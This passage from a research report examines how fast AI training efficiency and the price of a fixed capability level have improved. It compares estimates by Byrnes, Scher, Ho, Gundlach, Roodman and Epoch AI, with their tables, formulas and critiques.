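Byrnes credits improvements to the core learning method with perhaps a 10-fold efficiency gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, on top of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He gets this by roughly multiplying 2-fold to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, under 1.5-fold for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2-fold for tricks they didn't test. He treats methods that let models handle long texts separately because they save memory and he doesn't know how to express them as a multiplier. He also sets aside training with human feedback, training in step-by-step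 reasoning and the ability to process images. These made models more useful, but he doesn't think of them as doing the same thing with less compute.

Another category is optimisation for particular hardware, such as keeping more of each chip busy or storing numbers with fewer bits. Byrnes thinks this might bring a 20-fold gain over a careless first attempt, but there is a limit, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take up less than one bit. Companies have to redo much of the work whenever they change chips or build larger clusters, so a great deal of the effort only maintains the efficiency they already had.

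The remaining category is data, which includes text written by paid experts, synthetic text and distillation from larger models. Byrnes draws here on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although Millidge saw signs that new architectures and optimisers were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

Byrnes uses these categories to question Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves 4-fold a year. Over seven years that would compound to 16,000-fold, which he finds unbelievable. He suspects double counting. For example, a company that buys more chips might see their utilisation fall from 60% to 40% and then write better software to restore it. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, it counts the same improvement twice, because its compute total already includes the extra chips. After another commenter objected that Amodei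 was describing only the current rate, Byrnes softened his wording, but he still doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find.

In the sharpest reply, a commenter wrote that Gundlach and colleagues tested six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. The commenter listed about 15 that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 use, including Muon, which they estimated gives about a 2-fold gain. A member of Gundlach's team answered that most of these fall outside the period that both their study and the 2024 one cover. The commenter also reported that chip utilisation in large training runs stayed between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025. This supports Byrnes's view that optimisation mostly offsets the difficulties of larger clusters, and he adopted the point.

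Another commenter argued that post-training should count as efficiency, because a small model with post-training can match a larger one without it. This is a good argument against using Byrnes's 10-fold figure as a measure of all algorithmic progress, but it doesn't justify the 2024 estimate, which left post-training out.

### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat matched GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

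Byrnes suggests that this could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from optimisation and 8-fold from better data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat was trained on carefully filtered educational text. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, and Byrnes chose the others to see whether his explanation could fit. If the split is about right, methods and data together cut the compute 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

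A related competition, the nanoGPT speedrun, keeps the data fixed. Contributors race to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025. It then hardly changed until July, and reached 2 minutes 20 seconds three months later. This slowdown, from a 15-fold gain within a year to a 1.3-fold gain over the next nine months, looks like the ceiling Byrnes describes. But the contest uses one model size and one kind of machine, so entrants can tune for exactly that setup.

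The rate is faster when counted from 2019. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or 2.5-fold a year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a more controlled test. They chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy question-answering tests. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but going from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair reduced compute only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. As with the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overstates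 the combined gain.

All these runs are tiny, and Patel and Han expect the balance to change at larger scale. Careful filtering of the training text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity, but a large model can absorb nearly everything, and strict filtering may leave it too little to train on. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was to make huge runs possible, since older recipes become unstable or run out of memory at that scale, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP is too small to measure that benefit.

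### What small developers gain

If the largest gains require large training runs, published methods help small developers less than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, over a decade, algorithms improved only about 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, while chips improved 32-fold from Moore's law. Small developers may also find it harder to discover such methods, because an idea that matters at 10^25 FLOP can look mediocre when tested at 10^18.

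*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares efficiency gains at the compute frontier with gains at fixed compute, using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Along the compute frontier, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from switching to Transformers, so a small developer who had already switched gained very little afterwards. Even the slower rate may be too fast, because the baseline LSTM is a 2012 design and the newest innovations in the study date from 2023. Over those 11 years, a 155-fold gain is a doubling every 18 months.

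The disadvantage is much smaller for a follower with a large budget. Each tenfold reduction in compute shrinks the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by a factor of about 2.4. That is the strongest effect anyone has measured across these scales, and everyone has used Transformers for years. With the method Chen and colleagues tested, a developer with 8,000 times less compute than a 10^25 FLOP run would still reduce its compute needs 1.8-fold, compared with 2.7-fold for the larger run. Scale dependence therefore matters more for hobbyists and academic groups than for a rival company one or two years behind. Small developers can also distil from larger models, and they gain the most from data filtering if it does help small models most.

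Forethought concludes that a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than a 3-fold yearly efficiency gain implies, which weakens the case for also restricting research on algorithms. It also concludes that letting compute grow while slowing algorithmic research would work less well, because larger runs make good methods obvious. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM at today's scale.

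The first conclusion assumes researchers would keep finding the same kinds of methods under a cap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest researchers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and that a cap could lead them to look for methods that suit small runs. Forethought also concedes that its best evidence concerns pre-training loss. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models step-by-step reasoning, seems to work poorly on small models, but nobody has measured how its gains change with compute.

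## How fast a capability already reached becomes cheaper to train

Catch-up efficiency is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing score, and researchers can measure it from completed training runs. It can exceed frontier efficiency because followers know the score can be reached, often know which methods the leader used, and can train on the leader's outputs. But methods that save the most compute in the largest runs help the leader more, so catch-up efficiency may not always be higher.

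### Scher's estimate

Aaron Scher, who wrote *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. He took score levels of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65. For each level he listed the models that scored at least that much, in order of release. He kept only the record-setters, meaning those that needed less training compute than every earlier model on the list, and fitted a straight line to them:

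log10 F = c − s × t,

where F is training compute and t is the date in years. The compute needed for that level then falls 10^s-fold a year. At level 40, for example, s is 1.22, so the compute fell about 16-fold a year.

| Score to reach | Record-setters | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70-fold | 5 |
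| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11-fold | 0 |
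| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6-fold | 0 |

The median slope is 1.21, or 16-fold a year, which halves the compute about every three months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, giving more weight to levels with many record-setters and none to levels of 50 and above, where the records span less than two months. The weighted mean is 1.76, or 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. At this rate, the compute halves every two months.

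Most of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from two rows, levels 45 and 25. The weighted mean falls to 25-fold without level 45, and to 17-fold without both. The records at level 45 cover less than seven months, during which the fitted line falls about 300-fold. Extrapolating that to a full year gives the figure of 30,000. Grok 3, a very large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, set the first record at that level. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. As Scher points out, nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. The median summarizes the table better because it is much less sensitive to such cases.

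The estimate also depends on the choice of data. When Scher used only the compute estimates that Epoch AI is most confident in, the median was 13-fold and the weighted mean 47-fold. With every estimate included, they were 70-fold and 55-fold. An earlier version of his analysis gave about 200-fold, largely because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. Such errors matter a great deal because a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set a record for low compute and pull the line down, while an overestimate has no effect unless the model is the first to reach its level.

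Scher's overall judgement, which also takes earlier research into account, is a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Two Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. He estimated that the older one, Qwen2.5-72B, took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on its 72 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens of text and an extra 10% for post-training. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less. The pair fits the faster of his two rates, 57-fold a year, at which an 11-fold fall takes 7.1 months. At 16-fold a year, it would take more than ten months.

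Alibaba trained the newer model with one-eleventh of the compute, but the model cost about 11 times as much to run on the Intelligence Index. Scher estimates that cost at about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. The newer model reasons at length before answering, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving in training, though, because Scher also found the two models very close in ability before post-training. One pair of models from one company can't establish a general rate, but this pair suggests that an 11-fold saving in well under a year was possible without shifting work from training to running the model.

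### The same check on another scale

Ho and colleagues had done a very similar analysis in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They divided their capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and found the first model in each band whose training compute was known. They then looked for later models in the same band that set new lows for training compute, and fitted a line in the ten bands that had at least three. The yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

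They trust this result less than their main estimate of 6-fold a year, because the requirements leave few models in each band and the results vary so widely. The 400-fold and 300-fold results come from neighbouring bands that mostly overlap, and the result for the next band up is 10-fold. They also describe how the method can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that were a monthly rate of progress, the yearly rate would be 5^12-fold, or about 240 million-fold.

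The bands are also wide enough that a later model can set a record just by being weaker. By the study's average value for compute (k = 0.168), a model at the bottom of a band needs about a sixth as much compute as one at the top, even with no progress in algorithms. Scher avoids this problem by counting only models that reach or exceed a fixed score.

Scher thinks Ho and colleagues were wrong to trust the appendix less than their main estimate, because the main estimate takes its crucial parameter from only 12 models. He also objects that the main estimate leaves out distilled models, since followers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. That is a good reason to include them in an estimate of catch-up efficiency, but not of frontier efficiency, which was closer to what Ho and colleagues wanted to know. Putting the distilled models back in only changed the main method's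 result from 6-fold to about 5-fold.

### What the critics and Scher conceded

Scher published the full analysis on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter argued that its high rates came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Both are widely thought to have needed enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model that matched them would look efficient by comparison. The commenter wanted separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

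Scher had already tested for outliers by removing each record-setter in turn, recomputing the list of records and refitting the line. At eight of the nine levels he gives any weight, the slowest resulting rate was nearly 8-fold a year or faster. The exception was level 10, which has only three record-setters and where the rate could drop almost to zero. He then repeated the analysis without the two suspect models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold.

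The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the mean had changed a lot for the loss of effectively one model, Grok 3. The critic also noticed that the line at level 25 depended heavily on EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a tiny model whose high score the critic couldn't explain. Scher conceded that his data lack closed models whose compute isn't public. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly with less compute, making the line at that level less steep. The critic expected that, on the whole, the missing models instead made measured progress too slow.

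Other objections are that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training text over time. Either would make a small recent model look as capable as a large older one when it isn't. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Tuning has remained a concern. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test sets in its index to 40% to make the scores harder to game.

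They disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher counts training in step-by-step reasoning as algorithmic progress, just as an earlier analyst would have counted the Transformer. The critic replied that training compute was measured as a proxy for cost, and that it no longer works as one when a model can use more compute at inference instead. Scher answered that inference usually costs too little to stop anyone who wants to do harm, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic thought that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks that are worth paying for today. Which of them is right depends on the use. For a one-off attack, the obstacle is the cost of training or obtaining the model, whereas a company that runs a model millions of times a day also cares about running costs.

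Both agreed that catch-up efficiency improves by more than 3-fold a year. Another commenter said that if the cheap models were distilled from expensive ones, a developer working alone could not repeat the savings.

### A forecast for September 2026

In Scher's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, was the model that reached at least 65 on the Intelligence Index with the least training compute. It scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and the critic each made a checkable forecast of the lowest training compute that would be enough to score 65 a year later.

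| | Central forecast | Fall over the year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

After the argument, the two forecasts differed by less than a factor of two. The critic also expected this measure to overstate what they would call catch-up progress.

Nobody appears to have settled the forecast, and the index has changed too much to settle it directly. According to Artificial Analysis's version history, the version on which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 went out of use in December 2025. By 29 September 2026 the company was using version 4.3, which kept only three of the original ten tests. A model that scored 65 on that version would have been far stronger than either forecaster had in mind.

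A fair answer needs a model that is as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and has a reliable estimate of its training compute. According to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, 99 models now rank above it on the capabilities index, but it is hard to find out how little compute any of them took. Two models from Alibaba show the range of possible answers.

One is Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 in August 2026. The January re-basing alone had cut the top score from 73 to 50, and the tests got harder again in June, so the model would very probably score above 65 on the old scale. But if Alibaba trained its 27 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the number it used for Qwen2.5-72B, the run took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only slightly less than DeepSeek used, and it lies outside both intervals. To match Scher's central forecast, Alibaba would have had to train the model on only about 1.2 trillion tokens.

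The other is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token and should therefore have taken far less compute to train. It scored 43 on the January version, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). Reducing 65 in the same proportion as the top score gives about 45, so the model may or may not qualify. If it does, and if it took as much compute to train as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the compute required fell about 5-fold in the year. That is slower than either central forecast but inside both intervals.

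The starting point is also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model that Artificial Analysis dates to 1 December 2025, scored 66 on the same version of the index. Scher collected his data in mid-December, so he may have matched the later model's score with the earlier one's release date. In that case, the forecasts cover about ten months of progress rather than twelve.

### Capability per parameter

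Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B finished one point behind two Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. In November 2025, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a general rule for this kind of shrinkage, the "densing law", in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes how the team measured a model's *capability density*, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. The team estimated the first number by plotting the performance of a series of reference models against their number of parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 4. Among 51 open-weight models released between February 2023 and April 2025, the highest density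 doubled about every 3.5 months, or 11-fold a year.

That is close to the medians from Scher and from Ho and colleagues, but it is a different quantity. Training compute also depends on the amount of text, so it falls as fast as the number of parameters only if the developer doesn't use more text. Between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the number of parameters used for each token fell about 24-fold, but training compute fell only 11-fold because Alibaba trained the newer model on about twice as much text. The density figure may also reflect the choice of reference models and tests, and the team has an interest in the result because it develops small models itself.

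Higher density mostly helps people who want to run a model on their own machine. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. From May 2024 to May 2026, the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes while the best score rose from 10 to 47. Part of the rise came from storing each parameter with fewer bits, which let much larger models fit.

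Followers have learned to fit reasoning and coding skills into far fewer parameters, but a model still has to be large to recall many facts without looking them up. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, from capital cities to the research fields of obscure academics. Among 96 open-weight models released up to April 2026, newer models recalled no more facts than older ones with the same number of parameters. Other researchers who re-ran Li's code found many ambiguous questions in the test, but this result held in every variation of the analysis they tried.

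## How fast the price of using a given capability falls

Most people who use an AI capability never train a model. They pay a company to run one for them, or they rent chips and run an open-weight model. Their bill depends on how many tokens the model needs for a task, what the seller charges per token, and which models are on sale. The price of a fixed capability level combines all of these. For a score s and a date t,

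P(s, t) = the lowest cost per task among all models on sale at t that score at least s,

where

cost per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Output tokens include everything the model writes while it reasons, even if the user never sees it.

Sellers advertise the price per token, but changes in it can understate or overstate how fast a given capability gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) traces a 600-fold fall in list prices, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about 4-fold a year, and it understates the gain because the newer model is far better. But suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a task, while its successor costs $2 per million and uses 10,000 tokens to reason through the same task. The price per token falls fivefold, but the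 cost of the task doubles from 1 cent to 2.

The developer's cost is the amount it spends on running the model. The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after that spending, links cost to price:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

The cost of using the best model is different again, because the score it refers to keeps rising.

### The cheapest way to a set score

For Epoch AI, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated P(s, t), the lowest price of reaching a score s at date t, for dates since 2023. He used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of a given score fell 47% a quarter on average. That is a 13-fold fall in a year (0.53^4 = 0.079 of the price remains after four quarters).

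| Scores included | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any score, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Coarser evidence suggests that prices fell at a similar rate as far back as November 2021, and Roodman and Bye know of no other transformative technology whose price fell as fast.

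Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. They estimate that OpenAI's o3, which they date to 31 January 2025, could score 75% for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of about 725-fold (750-fold using the rounded prices). At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the actual fall was about 15 times what the average rate would give. The annual rate was roughly 80-fold, close to the rate in the table for newly reached scores.

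TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives the threshold for GPQA Diamond as 81.25%. This is probably the same level as a 75% threshold that excludes correct guesses. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows the answers to 75% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 75 + 25 ÷ 4 = 81.25% on average.

The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages, which matters to anyone worried about a dangerous one spreading. If the quarterly decline eases evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Difficulty may also play a part, because only scores that some model had reached by about mid-2024 could be two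 years old in this data, and those are easy by 2026 standards. The cheapest model that reaches them may already be so small that its price has little room to fall.

Prices on a single benchmark can also move in jumps. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

### Separating competition and chips from better methods

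Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a lower figure. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, always taking the cheapest provider, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. The tests were GPQA Diamond, AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software). For each test they fitted

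ln(price of running the test) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t,

where logit(Y) = ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and t is the date in years. At a constant score, the price falls e^(−β2)-fold a year. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
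| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, with cheaper chips divided out | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The second row covers open-weight models because any company can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Dividing the first row by the second gives the part that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition, about 1.2-fold a year on GPQA and 2.5-fold on AIME. Cheaper chips account for 1.43-fold. The remaining 3-fold covers everything that lets a developer get the same answer with fewer operations, including distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data.

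These estimates are imprecise. The 90% intervals run from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold for all models on GPQA and from 5-fold to 26-fold on AIME, and the open-weight rows rest on only 35 and 30 prices. The chip correction treats a 30% yearly improvement as a 30% fall in cost, but the data insight it comes from describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar. That would make the factor 1.3 and leave a fall of about 3.5-fold attributable to better methods. When the sample includes every open-weight model, not just the efficient ones, the price on GPQA fell only 1.2-fold and may not have fallen at all.

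Roodman's average is inside the AIME interval and just above the GPQA interval. His data also run into 2026, when prices seem to have fallen faster. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that Artificial Analysis's cost per task fell about 30-fold in the year to August 2026, and judges that the fall was accelerating. CatalystNeuro is a consultancy, and one year is a short period, but its estimate suggests that the 5-fold to 10-fold range is out of date.

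### How one cheap model produced both 9-fold and 900-fold

Epoch AI's earlier study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), reports the widest range of price declines in this literature. It used the scores of well-known models as milestones and tracked the lowest price per million tokens among models that matched each score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone.

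| Milestone | Period | First price | Last price | Yearly fall (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's 71% on HumanEval (programming) | Jun 2023 – Dec 2024 | $3.25 | $0.12 | 9-fold |
| GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond | Mar 2023 – Dec 2024 | $37.50 | $0.12 | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond | May 2024 – Dec 2024 | $7.50 | $0.12 | 900-fold |

All three rows end with Microsoft's Phi 4, on the same day. The yearly rates differ a hundredfold because the milestones start at different prices and dates. In the last row, the fitted line falls about 53-fold in seven months, which compounds to roughly 900-fold over a full year. The actual price fell 27-fold a year from GPT-4 to Phi 4, but the fitted line gives 40-fold because it starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's.

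Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They count the tokens each model uses, they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. In that early period, GPT-3.5 Turbo came out just over three months after GPT-3.5, cost a tenth as much per token, and scored slightly higher on a general knowledge test.

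But the 900-fold figure is better explained by the fact that the milestone was new and the period was short. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist. The early period can't explain the figure, which comes from the second half of 2024, within the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Counting tokens doesn't explain much of it either, since none of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table is a reasoning model.

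### Technology, margins or subsidy

Prices can fall because running a model gets cheaper, because sellers accept lower profit margins, or because investors cover part of the costs. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary raised the last possibility and expected the price curve to look much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

OpenAI's accounts allow a rough check on how much of the fall in price subsidies could explain. The company had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026) and spent $34 billion (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026), or 2.6 times its revenue. If all of that spending, including research, was a cost of serving users, and the company had made no loss two years earlier, prices at full cost would have fallen 169 ÷ 2.6 = 65-fold over the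 two years instead of 169-fold, which is still about 8-fold a year. A subsidy that stays the same proportion of cost doesn't affect the rate, because it lowers the first and last prices by the same factor.

The actual subsidy is probably much smaller than this, since a large part of the loss comes from research. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* ("OpenAI's rapid growth hits the brakes"), reports that OpenAI's gross margin was 42% in 2025 and 39% in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development that quarter, nearly four times its gross profit. By the formula above, the drop in margin accounts for a price cut of only 5%. Anthropic doesn't seem to be using its investors' money to subsidize prices either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion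 in the first half of 2026.

But company-wide averages can hide what happens to one product. In late July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, within weeks of its release. Unless the cost of running the model also fell, either the original margin was at least 80% and early buyers paid a large premium, or OpenAI now sells the model at a loss. In both cases, one pricing decision lowered the measured price fivefold.

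Prices for open-weight models are a better guide to costs, because a company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell it below cost when customers can easily move to another host. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, looked at what several providers charge for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that he considers close to the frontier. He suspects that frontier companies mostly don't subsidise their tokens. The fall of more than 4-fold a year in open-weight prices also suggests this, although investors could be covering losses at hosting companies.

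Technology therefore probably explains most of the fall over several years, while margins explain a good part of the very fast fall in the first few months. That split could change if demand is weaker than expected. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to huge purchases of computing power while its customers are free to leave. A company that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them may prefer to sell at almost any price, and the resulting price cuts would look like technical progress in a price index.

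### Work that somebody has to check

A benchmark has an answer key. In ordinary work, somebody has to check the output and try again if it is wrong. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Erol, El and colleagues, handles the retries by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. By this measure, prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. If each attempt costs c, each check costs k and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then

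cost per finished task = (c + k) ÷ p.

Suppose an attempt costs 30 cents, checking it takes $1 of somebody's time, and three attempts in four succeed. A finished task then costs $1.73. If the price of an attempt falls about 725-fold to 0.04 cents, as it did on GPQA Diamond, a finished task costs $1.33, a saving of 23%. Even a free model would save almost nothing further, whereas raising the success rate to 95% would cut the cost to $1.05.

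Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary called this the price of trust, and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. How much more slowly depends on k. Benchmark prices should carry over fairly well to much of software development, because a computer can run a program's tests for almost nothing, and to some kinds of hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. They carry over badly to legal advice or medical research, where an expert has to check the work.

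Few measurements cover longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall 4.7-fold a year, but they had only 13 prices, and the interval runs from 0.7-fold (a price rise) to 32-fold.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of a given model fell about 10% a year. The quality-adjusted price per token roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

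Zhu's results can be consistent with Roodman's because Zhu's index follows prices across the market, while Roodman tracks only the cheapest model that is good enough. A user gets Roodman's rate by switching whenever a cheaper model that is good enough appears, but finding out which models are good enough for one's own work takes time and money.

Zhu also repeated the calculation without the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original 0.73. Roodman also relies on public benchmarks, so his figure may be sensitive to the same problem.

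### Why the best model costs more each year

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell. In a hypothetical case using rates at the low end of their ranges, the price of a given score falls fivefold a year while the cost of running the best model triples.

| Score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
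|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **$1.00** | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| 60 | – | **$3.00** | $0.60 |
| 70 | – | – | **$9.00** |

The price in each row falls, but a user who always buys the best model (in bold) pays nine times as much after two years. In year 1, the last ten points cost 14 times as much as the first fifty. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by a researcher who worked on Epoch AI's 2025 study, explains that the gap is so large because reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them. Near the limit of what a model can do, a small gain in accuracy can take many times more tokens. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

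Some of the apparent progress in AI reflects higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year among the efficient models, but only by 0.68 after Gundlach and colleagues controlled for the cost of the run. A model that scores 50% would reach 79% a year later at the first rate and 66% at the second. Roughly half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending, compared with about 15% on AIME and 20% on SWE-bench Verified. These are only associations, and among the seven models that successively held the GPQA record, controlling for cost made no difference.

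Progress at a fixed budget can still be very quick. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run scored about the same as a model from three months earlier that cost $1.00 to run.

Falling AI prices may not lower users' bills, even for those who never buy the best model. CatalystNeuro expects total spending to rise as prices fall, because people find uses that weren't worth paying for before, such as having a model read every paper on a topic. Higher prices at the frontier, meanwhile, limit who can use a new capability first. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the strongest models may become concentrated among organisations with large budgets. Testing those models is also getting harder for outsiders, since a single run of SWE-bench Verified can now cost thousands of dollars.

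## Experience curves in solar power, semiconductors and other technologies

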